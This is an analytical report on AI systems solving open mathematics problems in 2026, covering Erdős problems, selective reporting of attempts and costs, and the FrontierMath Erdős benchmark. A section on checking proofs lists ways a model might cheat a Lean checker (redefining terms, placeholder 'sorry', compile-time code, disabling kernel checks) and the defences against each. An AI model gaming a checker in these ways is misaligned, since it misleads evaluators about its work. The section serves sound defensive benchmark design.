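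The mistake came from the word "open", which Bloom's site applies to a problem until he learns of a solution. Erdős's questions are scattered over many disorganised sources. In a chapter of OpenAI's *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe the work more accurately. GPT-5 located published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved, and partial results on ten others. The search was useful because mathematicians had wasted time on problems whose solutions were already in print, but it provides almost no evidence of how many of the ten problems GPT-5 could have solved by itself.

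Within a few months, models were writing their own proofs, but old solutions kept turning up. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one of these problems, number 397, had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The solution to Erdős Problem #728 held up better. Kevin Barreto announced a proof on 4 January. Two days later, after a further exchange with GPT-5.2 Pro, Harmonic's system Aristotle produced a complete Lean proof. KoishiChan, a forum user who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, found none for #728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no known earlier solution. The problem was minor, though,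 and was solved with known methods.

### Four famous results of 2026

Much bigger results followed. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine mathematicians, including Bloom, verified the result. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published that August, that it found the disproof while evaluating the model, and lists five later papers by mathematicians who built on it. Companies usually evaluate a model on many problems, so this was probably the best of a larger number of attempts.

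The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps from a space to itself whose coordinates are polynomials. It says that such a map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is a nonzero constant. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three dimensions that he said he had found using Claude Fable 5. One can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that this one was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

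Adamczewski and Bloom, who cite both results, say it is unclear how much mathematicians guided the models, because the companies have not published the prompts and conversations behind such results. The number of attempts and the computing cost often remain secret too.

In October an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply only for a moment, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated. The proof covers every dimension and also settles two other central conjectures of analysis, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, an article on the Chinese site DoNews, that OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day. These dates show how quickly OpenAI formalised the proof,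 but not how many runs failed before one succeeded.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, which tightly constrains how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof, again found with Claude, consisting of 175,187 Lean files. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that every file compiled and that a second, independently written checker found no errors in the roughly 1.5 million declarations that the theorems depend on.

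Alpöge describes the human guidance in more detail than the reports on the other three results do. He had planned since his student days to work on the problem, and had tried to learn any tools that might help. He chose the approach, which was to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and steered the work towards a similar situation for the full problem. Claude then supplied much of the technical argument and, Alpöge writes, "far outpaced me near the finish line". Some of that argument involved automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, an area in which he says he has little mastery.

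The timeline he published, which Claude compiled, starts on 6 October, about six weeks before the announcement. He describes "incredible confusion" along the way, but doesn't say how many approaches failed or what the work cost. The proof therefore shows what Claude could do with an expert who had prepared for this problem for years, but not whether Claude would have found a proof from the problem statement alone.

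### Tao's criticisms

In a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Tao said that most evidence of this kind had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". He criticised reporting bias and how often people leave out the number of attempts, the computation used, the amount of human help and the overlap with earlier literature. He added that AI companies have a financial incentive to produce achievements that are easy to quote, and that people sometimes confuse whether AI can do something with whether they want it to.

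When an announcement omits the computation used, readers can't tell whether a university department could afford to do the same, because costs vary enormously. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A month later it published hundreds of results that had taken an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

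Human help can also be less obvious than a hint about the proof. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company started on Navier–Stokes after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major mathematics problem. A company that hears of another system's success has more reason to think that spending millions on a hard problem may pay off. Mathematicians benefit from such rumours too, but they would normally mention them if they claimed to have worked alone.

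Overlap with the literature is the hardest of Tao's points to settle, since even a new proof may rest on theory that took people decades to develop. The mathematician Peter Sarnak has suggested an experiment that would remove much of this help. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems that write formal proofs, describes his "AlphaZero Test", in which a system would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without outside data or theory. This would be far harder than any test mathematicians face, because they can use what others have proved. The results of 2026 show what systems can do with existing theory, but Sarnak's test would measure whether a system can develop a theory from scratch.

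None of these criticisms casts doubt on the proofs. A Lean proof is equally correct whether it took one attempt or a thousand, and a counterexample refutes the Jacobian conjecture however much it cost to find. The missing information matters only when someone uses the results to judge how often AI succeeds, how cheaply, or with how little help. Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to answer those questions, using a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget.

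### What a count of attempts adds

George Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026), whose work Adamczewski and Bloom describe, ran an AI agent on all 353 Erdős problem statements that volunteers had written in Lean. The agent resolved nine of them, or 2.5%. Readers of an announcement that mentioned only those nine would not have known that the agent had failed on the other 344.

The number of successes also depends on what counts as a problem. The 353 statements include separate parts of the same problem, and variants that are easier or harder than the original. The nine that the agent resolved belong to seven problems:

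- For four problems (numbers 26, 125, 152 and 846) the result is unambiguous. In one of these cases the agent disproved a weaker variant, which is a stronger result.
- For number 741 the answer depends on the meaning of "density". The agent disproved the statement on one reading and proved it on another, while a third reading is still open.
- For number 12 it settled two of three parts.
- For number 138 it resolved only a variant.

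The same experiment can therefore be reported with a headline figure of nine, seven or four. Its 2.5% success rate also covers only the statements that volunteers happened to have formalised. These may be easier than the average Erdős problem, because simple statements are easier to write in Lean.

Google DeepMind had earlier gone through 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. *From Solvers to Research* gives the number of resulting answers as 13, but most were existing solutions that the system had located or rediscovered, so 13 out of 700 overstates the rate at which it proved new theorems. *LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper on formalising AI-found proofs, says that DeepMind reported four autonomous solutions, which would be 0.6% of the list. The success rate on problems that were actually open is slightly higher, because the existing solutions show that some of the 700 had already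 been solved.

When OpenAI announced ten further results in August 2026, from an early version of GPT-6 Astra, it did not say how many problems it had tried without success, as Willison (2026) noted. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as confirming that "we did try other major problems without success". In a social media post, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour among mathematicians in San Francisco that OpenAI had tried around 500 problems. The rumour is poor evidence, but it would imply a success rate of about 2%.

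Counting failed attempts would also raise the price of each solution. OpenAI said that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Its wording suggests a total for all ten, or $200 each, although Willison took it to mean $2,000 each. If the rumour is right and a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each solution really cost 50 times as much, either $10,000 or $100,000. $10,000 would still be a low price for a result that mathematicians had failed to get for at least a decade.

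In October OpenAI disclosed more about its failures. On 6 October it published 722 AI-written manuscripts covering 372 families of problems (Xie, *What the Machine Invented*, 2026). The company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted how many of the results were complete solutions and how many had a complete proof in Lean. Their percentages give three different success rates.

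| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result, including special cases | 372 | 9% |
| Full solution, according to OpenAI | about 234 | 6% |
| Complete Lean proof by 10 October | about 156 | 4% |

All three rates are approximate. The 372 are families, so if a family contains several of the 4,000 problems, the true rate per problem is higher. The Lean figure is a minimum because OpenAI said it would keep adding formal proofs. The figure for full solutions could fall because some manuscripts may be wrong. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean proof "could have issues". Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics.

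The average of three hours' computing covers only the results that OpenAI published, so it should be corrected in the same way as the August price. If the failed attempts took as long, the company used about 32 hours per result and 51 per full solution. The average may also not apply to the most famous results. OpenAI said that one of them, a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours.

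More is known about human guidance in this release than in the earlier ones. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check the other prompts for hints.

A 9% success rate on thousands of open problems, with three hours of computing and one prompt, is impressive, but it is much lower than the 45% that OpenAI had announced earlier, according to Leech and colleagues. Both figures could be correct if the lists of problems differed. Without both lists, nobody can tell which figure better predicts the model's performance on a new problem.

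Announced successes need to be checked, as well as compared with the number of attempts. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a benchmark of open problems. At the researchers' request, OpenAI tested its internal models and harness on the benchmark. It sent back proposed solutions to 21 problems, and the researchers accepted ten as genuine. The researchers had earlier run GPT-6 Astra on the same problems for two hours each, and none of its solutions had passed their checks.

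### Years open and human effort

News reports often convey a problem's difficulty by how long it had been open. For its August announcement, OpenAI used a similar measure, choosing results on problems that had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". But time without progress doesn't distinguish problems that many specialists failed to solve from problems that nobody tried.

Many Erdős problems belong in the second group. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that many never attracted much attention, and Bloom adds that mathematicians had forgotten many of the ones that AI solved until his website popularised them. Number 1051, one of the four that DeepMind reported solving autonomously, dates from 1980, but its age alone doesn't show how much time people had spent on it.

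The time a problem has been listed as open can be a very misleading guide to its difficulty. Problem 397 stayed on the list for years after it had been set in a contest for school students, who had a few hours to solve it. The students were some of the best young problem-solvers in China, but a problem suited to a timed exam is not one that the mathematical community had tried and failed to solve.

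Published partial results are a better guide to a problem's difficulty, because they show that capable people worked on it and got stuck. By this standard the local smoothing conjecture was very hard. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved one consequence of the full conjecture, the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, only in 2025. The model's proof covers every dimension, which goes well beyond what leading specialists had recently proved.

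Bloom makes the same distinction for Erdős problems. He counts the unit distance conjecture and two problems from OpenAI's August release, numbers 146 and 183, among the famous ones, which had already been the subject of numerous papers and partial results. He calls their solution "a watershed moment" for AI in research. He estimates that by August 2026 AI had solved about three to five Erdős problems as significant and difficult as the 68 he chose for FrontierMath Erdős. A much longer list of solved Erdős problems without those would have been less impressive.

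Published work is still an imperfect measure of effort, because mathematicians seldom write papers about approaches that failed. Mathematicians who believe a conjecture also usually try to prove it, and years of such attempts are weak evidence that a counterexample is hard to find. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change in known methods that everyone happened to miss.

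### Does solving an open problem make a model better than any human?

Solving an open problem is stronger evidence that a model outperformed mathematicians on that one problem if many of them had tried to solve it. Many specialists worked on the unit distance conjecture for decades and failed, so it is fair to say that the model did something none of them had done with the time and ideas available to them. When a model solves an obscure problem that one person looked at in 1980, it is being compared with almost nobody.

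This does not show that the model would outrank mathematicians on other problems. People score zero on any list of open problems, because a problem leaves the list as soon as somebody solves it. First Proof's selection rule instead guaranteed people a perfect score. Neither score shows how people would do on problems chosen for other reasons.

A fair comparison would fix a list of problems in advance and then record which ones people and AI systems each solved over the same period. Bloom's website comes close to such a record. At the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems, of which 420 were no longer open, according to Sawhney and Sellke. By the time Epoch AI announced its benchmark the following September, it listed 1,217, of which 565 were no longer open. The increase of 145 in problems no longer open includes new proofs by people, new proofs by AI and old solutions that someone found,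 as well as any problems that had already been solved when Bloom added them. The totals don't separate these, so they can't show whether people or AI solved more.

Such a record would still not give a simple rank, because people and AI systems work differently. A mathematician may spend years on one conjecture, while OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems across most of mathematics. No person could carefully read that many research problems in a few months. A specialist might have a better chance than the model on any particular one of them and still solve far fewer in total, so breadth is a separate advantage from being better at a given problem. In April 2026, Tao said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that AI would let mathematicians "solve thousands of problems at once and start doing statistical studies".

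Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, takes the more limited view that models are superhuman at some mathematical tasks. The experience of the Fields Medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin supports this. In an interview published in December 2025, he described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription, but by August 2026 he reported that the best models surpassed him on some tasks, according to *From Solvers to Research*. Litt's view doesn't require an overall ranking of models against mathematicians, and models could still be worse than people at other tasks, such as choosing which questions are worth asking.

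A single famous result is nevertheless enough to show that AI can contribute to a proof that the best mathematicians had sought for generations, which a sceptic could reasonably have doubted before 2026. Scores on benchmarks with known answers, such as FrontierMath, could not have shown this, because people had already answered every question in them. The Riemann hypothesis does show it, and would do so even if Claude had failed on a thousand other problems first.

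For a mathematician deciding whether to try a model on their own open problem, the 4 to 9% from OpenAI's October release is a better starting point than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although their problem may be much easier or harder than the ones OpenAI chose.

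## FrontierMath Erdős: a fixed list of open problems with a fixed budget

The success rate of 4 to 9% in OpenAI's October release depends on which 4,000 or so problems the company chose to try. FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI announced on 1 September 2026, instead uses a public list of 68 conjectures that were open in August, and every model attempts all of them on the same budget. There is no answer key, so a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

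Thomas Bloom chose the conjectures from the 652 open problems on his website. He included a problem only if a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. One of his choices is the conjecture that only finitely many powers of 2 have just the digits 0 and 1 in base 3. Two that do are 4 (11) and 256 (100111). He set no upper limit on difficulty, so some problems may stay open for a long time.

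The 68 conjectures cover 65 problems. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem, for instance, is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. The benchmark has one conjecture for each value, because a model must be given a statement to prove or disprove. A proof that the answer is 5 would also refute the other two conjectures, so one theorem could earn three of the 68 points.

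Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It can run programs, hand parts of the work to copies of itself, and check its remaining budget. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

This design removes most of the faults that Tao found in announced solutions. Epoch AI reports the failures along with the successes, states the budget, and gives the models no human help. The results are also comparable because all the models attempt the same problems, whereas in announcements each company picks its own. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that solutions may still overlap with earlier literature.

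### Checking proofs against cheating

A model that can't find a proof may find a way to fool the checker instead. Epoch AI therefore checks proofs with Comparator, which Lean's developers designed to withstand deliberate cheating. The model and Comparator run in separate isolated environments. Only the text of the proof passes between them, so a model gains nothing by tampering with its own copy of Lean.

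| Possible trick | Defence |
|---|---|
| Prove a theorem that merely resembles the conjecture | The statement must be identical to Epoch AI's copy |
| Redefine a term, such as "prime", so that the conjecture becomes trivial | Every definition that the statement depends on must also be identical |
| Assume the result, or fill a gap with Lean's placeholder "sorry" | Comparator allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and the placeholder adds another |
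| Include code that runs during compilation and alters the verdict | Comparator compiles the proof in a sandbox and computes the verdict outside it |
| Switch off Lean's own checks | Comparator passes the whole proof through Lean's kernel again |

The result still depends on the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox being sound, and on the Lean statements accurately expressing the original conjectures. Fifty of the statements come from Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI warned at the launch that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors might remain.

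A mistranslated conjecture could raise a score, unlike most of the wrong answers in FrontierMath's old key. If the Lean version accidentally includes a trivial case that the original excludes, a model could disprove it without serious mathematics. This probably did not happen with the solutions found so far, because Bloom has worked through the ideas behind each one and written an informal account.

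### Two solutions against none

Epoch AI tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra disproved problem #74 for $218 and proved #126 for $247. OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did not solve any of the problems, and neither did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Fable 5.1.

On its own, this run is weak evidence that Astra is better than any particular one of the others. Fisher's exact test treats the number of solutions as given and calculates how often chance would divide them so unevenly. Suppose Astra and one other model are equally good, and two solutions fall at random among their 136 attempts. The probability that both fall to the same model is

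2 × C(68, 2) / C(136, 2) = 2 × 2,278 / 9,180 ≈ 0.50

If two models were equally capable, one of them would therefore find both solutions about half the time. If all five models were equally capable, a single model would find both about 20% of the time.

Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and variations in the harness. The table includes these attempts as well as the benchmark run.

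| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The repeated successes on #74 and #126 are much better evidence than the original score. Each success cost less than $300, so Astra would probably score at least 2 out of 68 again if Epoch AI repeated the benchmark.

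Astra's repeat attempts also strengthen the comparison with the other models, each of which tried each problem once and failed. This comparison excludes Astra's benchmark run, since its successes are the reason these two problems were singled out. That leaves five successes by Astra on #74 and one failure by, say, Fable 5.1. If the two models were equally good at this problem, the failure was equally likely to be any of the six attempts, so it had a 1 in 6 chance of being Fable's. The same reasoning gives 1 in 4 for #126. The chance of both is 1 in 24, or about 4%, compared with 50% from the benchmark scores alone. The changes of harness may have helped Astra, but repeating the other models' attempts too would settle whether it is better at these problems.

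Astra sometimes solved the same problem in different ways. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs of #74 contain three distinct arguments, as do the four proofs of #126. The proofs of #126 also established results of different strength. This variety makes it less likely that Astra was recalling a solution from an obscure paper.

### What a solution costs

OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Epoch AI ran the benchmark, so the harness estimated costs using the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra actually cost about twice as much. Attempts that stopped at an estimated $300 had cost $545 to $572.

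Epoch AI later recalculated the costs and counted only solutions that Astra had found for $300 or less. This excluded the $405 disproof of #1 and lowered the score from three conjectures to two. The correction could not fully recreate the intended test, because the budget tool still showed about $140 left when Astra had already spent $300. With an accurate figure, Astra might have worked differently and solved more or fewer problems.

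Including failures, the corrected run cost about $10,100 per solution. The two successes cost $465 together and the 66 failures count as $300 each, for a total of $20,265. Adamczewski and Bloom round the cost per solution to $10,000 and suggest that it may be a modest price for an important open problem. The two successful attempts cost an average of $233, so a company that announced only the successes and their cost would make its solutions look 44 times cheaper than they were.

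The estimate is rough because it is based on only two successes. The 95% Wilson interval for 2 out of 68 is 0.8% to 10%, which implies a cost of about $3,000 to $37,000 per solution on similar problems.

A mathematician also can't expect to buy the solution to a particular problem for $10,000, which is the average cost of a solution for someone who tries the whole list and accepts whichever solutions turn up. Astra disproved #74 for an average of $159, but it never solved 63 other conjectures. On 56 of those, it failed two to five times each, 172 times in total. A mathematician could spend $10,000 on 33 more attempts at one of those 56 and still have no solution.

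Spending more produced more solutions. Astra solved #1, #548 and #571 only in attempts that cost over $300. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five conjectures solved. That figure is hard to interpret because some of the money went on solving the same problems again, and Epoch AI attempted some problems more often than others. The uneven number of attempts also means that five out of 68 is not a pass@k score.

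### The disproof of problem #1

The first problem on Bloom's website concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of 2 have this property. The 16 subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8}, counting the empty one, have the sums 0 to 15. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest member is 7 instead of 8.

The question is how small the largest member, N, can be in a set of n positive integers whose subsets all have different sums. There are 2ⁿ subsets, and their sums all lie between 0 and n × N, so N must be at least about 2ⁿ/n. Erdős conjectured a stronger limit, that N is never less than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The ratio N/2ⁿ is 1/2 for the powers of 2 and 7/16, or about 0.44, for {3, 5, 6, 7}. Before Astra's construction, the best was one that Tom Bohman published in 1998, which lowered the ratio to about 0.22.

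Astra proved that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest member below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The proof constructs larger and larger matrices whose determinants shrink towards zero, and uses them to build the sets. It does not show how large a set must be to get below a given fraction, although Adamczewski and Bloom think a little more work could fill this gap. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points) and found this more natural.

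Erdős called the question "perhaps my first serious problem". It dates from 1931, when he was 18, and is probably the oldest of his problems to have stayed open so long. This solution exceeded the budget by $105, so it is not included in the benchmark score. The budget rule is still worth keeping, because with exceptions for famous problems, models would no longer be compared on equal terms.

Mathematicians will need longer to judge how original the five solutions are. The Erdős–Sós conjecture (#548), from 1962, turned out to have a surprisingly short proof. Bloom considers the proof of #571 the most difficult of the five, and it is not yet clear how that proof relates to the extensive earlier work on the problem.

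### Other ways to recognise a solution

| Benchmark | Size | What a system submits | How evaluators check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 conjectures | A proof or disproof in Lean | Comparator |
| OEIS Open | 492 conjectures | A proof or disproof in Lean | Lean |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | 50 problems | An object, such as a graph or a polynomial | A program written for each problem |
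| HorizonMath | 101 problems | A formula, a construction or a better solution to an optimisation problem | Numerical and computational tests |

Epoch AI's other benchmark of open problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, contains questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, according to the January 2026 announcement of its pilot version, *FrontierMath*. An editorial board of mathematicians helped sort the problems by significance, so the benchmark relies less on one person's judgment than Bloom's list does.

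Both this benchmark and HorizonMath include only problems whose solution is an object that a computer can check. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that passing the check may not amount to a proof. Some HorizonMath problems ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can only calculate numerically. A familiar solved example is the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which is about 1.6449 and equals π²/6. HorizonMath accepts a formula if it matches the known value to high precision. A match is strong evidence, but HorizonMath's developers say that such answers are "best regarded as conjectures until proven". A system could also cheat by submitting the decimals themselves, so HorizonMath uses an AI judge to reject those submissions.

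Programs written for individual problems can also be wrong. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems from FrontierMath: Open Problems because their programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

The requested object may also not exist. Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40% of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems are unsolvable in the required form, so a perfect system might score between 60 and 90%. In FrontierMath Erdős, a model can instead prove that a conjecture is false. This mattered for #74, which concerns networks that become two-colourable after the removal of very few links. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that some of these networks still need infinitely many colours. Astra proved that three colours are always enough if the number of links to remove grows slowly enough. It would therefore have been impossible to produce an example of the kind they suspected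 existed. A Lean task can still be impossible if the standard axioms don't settle the conjecture either way, but this is probably rare.

OEIS Open, which Adamczewski also created, has the same advantage. AI translated its 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Having that many makes it possible to measure small differences between models more precisely, but the mathematical significance of the conjectures is uncertain. In tests on OEIS Open, neither the more elaborate harness nor the collection of papers improved results over a basic agent. Epoch AI included both in FrontierMath Erdős anyway, in case later models make better use of them.

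Referees like those in First Proof can grade results that are hard to state in Lean, but someone has to pay or persuade them to read each new system's proofs.

### One mathematician's list

Bloom calls his selection "a very personal and subjective judgement" and expects other mathematicians would choose differently. With so few solutions, the score is sensitive to his choices. If he had replaced #74 and #126 with two problems Astra could not solve, all five models would have scored zero. A second list by another expert would show how much the result depends on who chooses the problems.

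The topics are mostly Erdős's favourites, such as combinatorics and number theory, which may suit AI unusually well. By August 2026, AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from his problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Epoch AI expects progress on the list to correlate with progress in mathematics generally, but considers this far from certain. OpenAI's October results, which span most broad areas of mathematics, suggest that AI's success extends well beyond these topics.

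Having to write proofs in Lean makes the task harder for the models. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of the extra length came from a deep theorem that the paper could cite but that Lean's library did not contain. If this conjecture had been on Bloom's list, a model could have found the same argument and still run out of money before finishing the Lean proof. The 3% therefore measures how often models both discover and formalise a proof for $300, and the rate of discovery alone may be higher.

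The benchmark also gives no credit for some results that mathematicians would value. For example, a model would score zero for proving that one of the Erdős conjectures implies the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Experts would often consider such a result definitive, because it would show that the Erdős conjecture is at least as hard to prove as the Collatz conjecture.

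### Seventeen solutions by the end of October

The figure of 63 unsolved conjectures was soon out of date. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 had solutions, according to Epoch AI. Many of these solutions came at once, from OpenAI's October release.

These 17 do not amount to a benchmark score of 25%, because they include solutions by anyone, with or without AI, on any budget. OpenAI's release came from a newer internal model, and the company was free to add Lean proofs later. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's published results cost $100 to $1,000 in computing, so OpenAI may not have spent much more per success than Epoch AI allows. A stronger model and the freedom to write in ordinary language may explain more of the difference than money does, but separating these causes would require running that model under the benchmark's rules.

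The new solutions will make contamination a problem for later models, which may have been trained on all 17. None of the models that Epoch AI had tested by 29 October had training data from after June 2026, so none could have learned a solution from it. Epoch AI plans to leave out problems that were solved before a model's training data ends, and to compare all models on the rest.

That keeps the comparison fair but changes what the scores mean. Leaving out all 17 problems would reduce the list to 51, and Astra's score would fall from 2 out of 68 to 0 out of 51, because both problems it solved are among those removed. The remaining problems are also probably harder than the ones AI solved first. A later model that scored 3% on the shorter list would therefore have done better than Astra, which scored about 3% on the full list. Failures are easy to interpret even on the full list, because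 a model that can't solve a problem whose solution it may have read probably couldn't have solved it unaided.

### What a human baseline could be

djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that "Frontier AI systems have recently become superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems." People start with a score of zero on any list of open problems, including Bloom's, so any model that solves even one problem beats them.

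A literal human version of the test would give a mathematician one attempt at each problem, with $300 and 72 hours of work, and require a proof in Lean. Almost everyone would score zero, because mathematicians have already studied most of these problems extensively over decades, and few could formalise a new result that quickly even if they found one. Beating this baseline would show that AI is faster and cheaper, which is already clear.

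A more informative baseline would be the rate at which the whole profession solves such problems without AI. Nobody has measured that rate for problems of this standard. At 2% a year, mathematicians would be expected to solve 1.4 of the 68 problems in a year, and Astra's two solutions would equal about a year and a half of the profession's work on the list. At 10% a year, the two solutions would equal three and a half months of work.

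One way to make an estimate is to take a list of the problems that seemed most important in, say, 2015, and count how many of them people had solved by 2025. The list would have to include the problems that have since been solved, which Bloom's list leaves out. Its compiler would also have to ignore what happened after 2015, because a solved problem can look easier or more important in hindsight. A list published at the time would reduce this risk.

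Bloom's list could serve as such a record from August 2026 onwards, since the benchmark's website includes solutions by both people and AI. But mathematicians who work without AI are becoming hard to find. According to Epoch AI, 25% of new mathematics preprints in August acknowledged using it, up from 4% in April. People also have less reason to spend years on a conjecture that an AI system might settle first, so a low count of human solutions after 2026 would partly reflect less effort.

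## Rankings of models against one another

Few mathematicians have taken a research-level benchmark, so most published rankings compare AI models only with one another. A model's rank depends on which other models companies have released so far, and it drops when a better one comes out, even though the model hasn't changed. By contrast, a student who finished tenth in the 2025 Putnam keeps that rank permanently, because it compares them only with the people who entered that year.

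The top-ranked model changes often. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next longest lead lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The lead changed seven times between August 2025 and June 2026, based on Epoch AI's list of leaders.

The ECI combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Math-ECI is a version that uses only the mathematics benchmarks. In September 2026, Barry and Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had a record Math-ECI of 170.

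### How the index works

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different tests. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is a logistic curve, which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

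Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives figures for two benchmarks, WeirdML (machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles). Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is much steeper. Here are the predicted scores for two imaginary models.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Model B, ability 150 | 59% | 72% |

For Model B on WeirdML, α(C − D) is 0.08 × 4.6, or about 0.37, and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.37)) is 0.59. The two models are ten points apart in ability, which makes a difference of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

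Evaluators can also use the formula to estimate a model's ability from its benchmark score. Scores of 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, for example, both correspond to an ability of about 150. Evaluators can therefore compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided they know each benchmark's difficulty and slope.

Ho and colleagues estimated the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from 1,324 scores. These covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible combinations. A program searched for the values that best reproduced the scores, so nobody decided by hand which benchmarks were hard. The method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

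The curve also assumes that a strong enough model can approach 100%. Wrong answer keys break this assumption, as they did on the old FrontierMath.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and worse on a benchmark that involves images. Barry (2026), in *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math*, found that Claude models also tended to do worse than predicted in mathematics, although the gap was within one point for the two latest Opus models.

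Math-ECI allows for such differences. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Math-ECI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index but recalculates each model's ability from its mathematics scores alone. Two such scores are enough to include a model. Astra's general ECI in September was 166. Its Math-ECI of 170 means it did as well on the mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170.

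### What a point means

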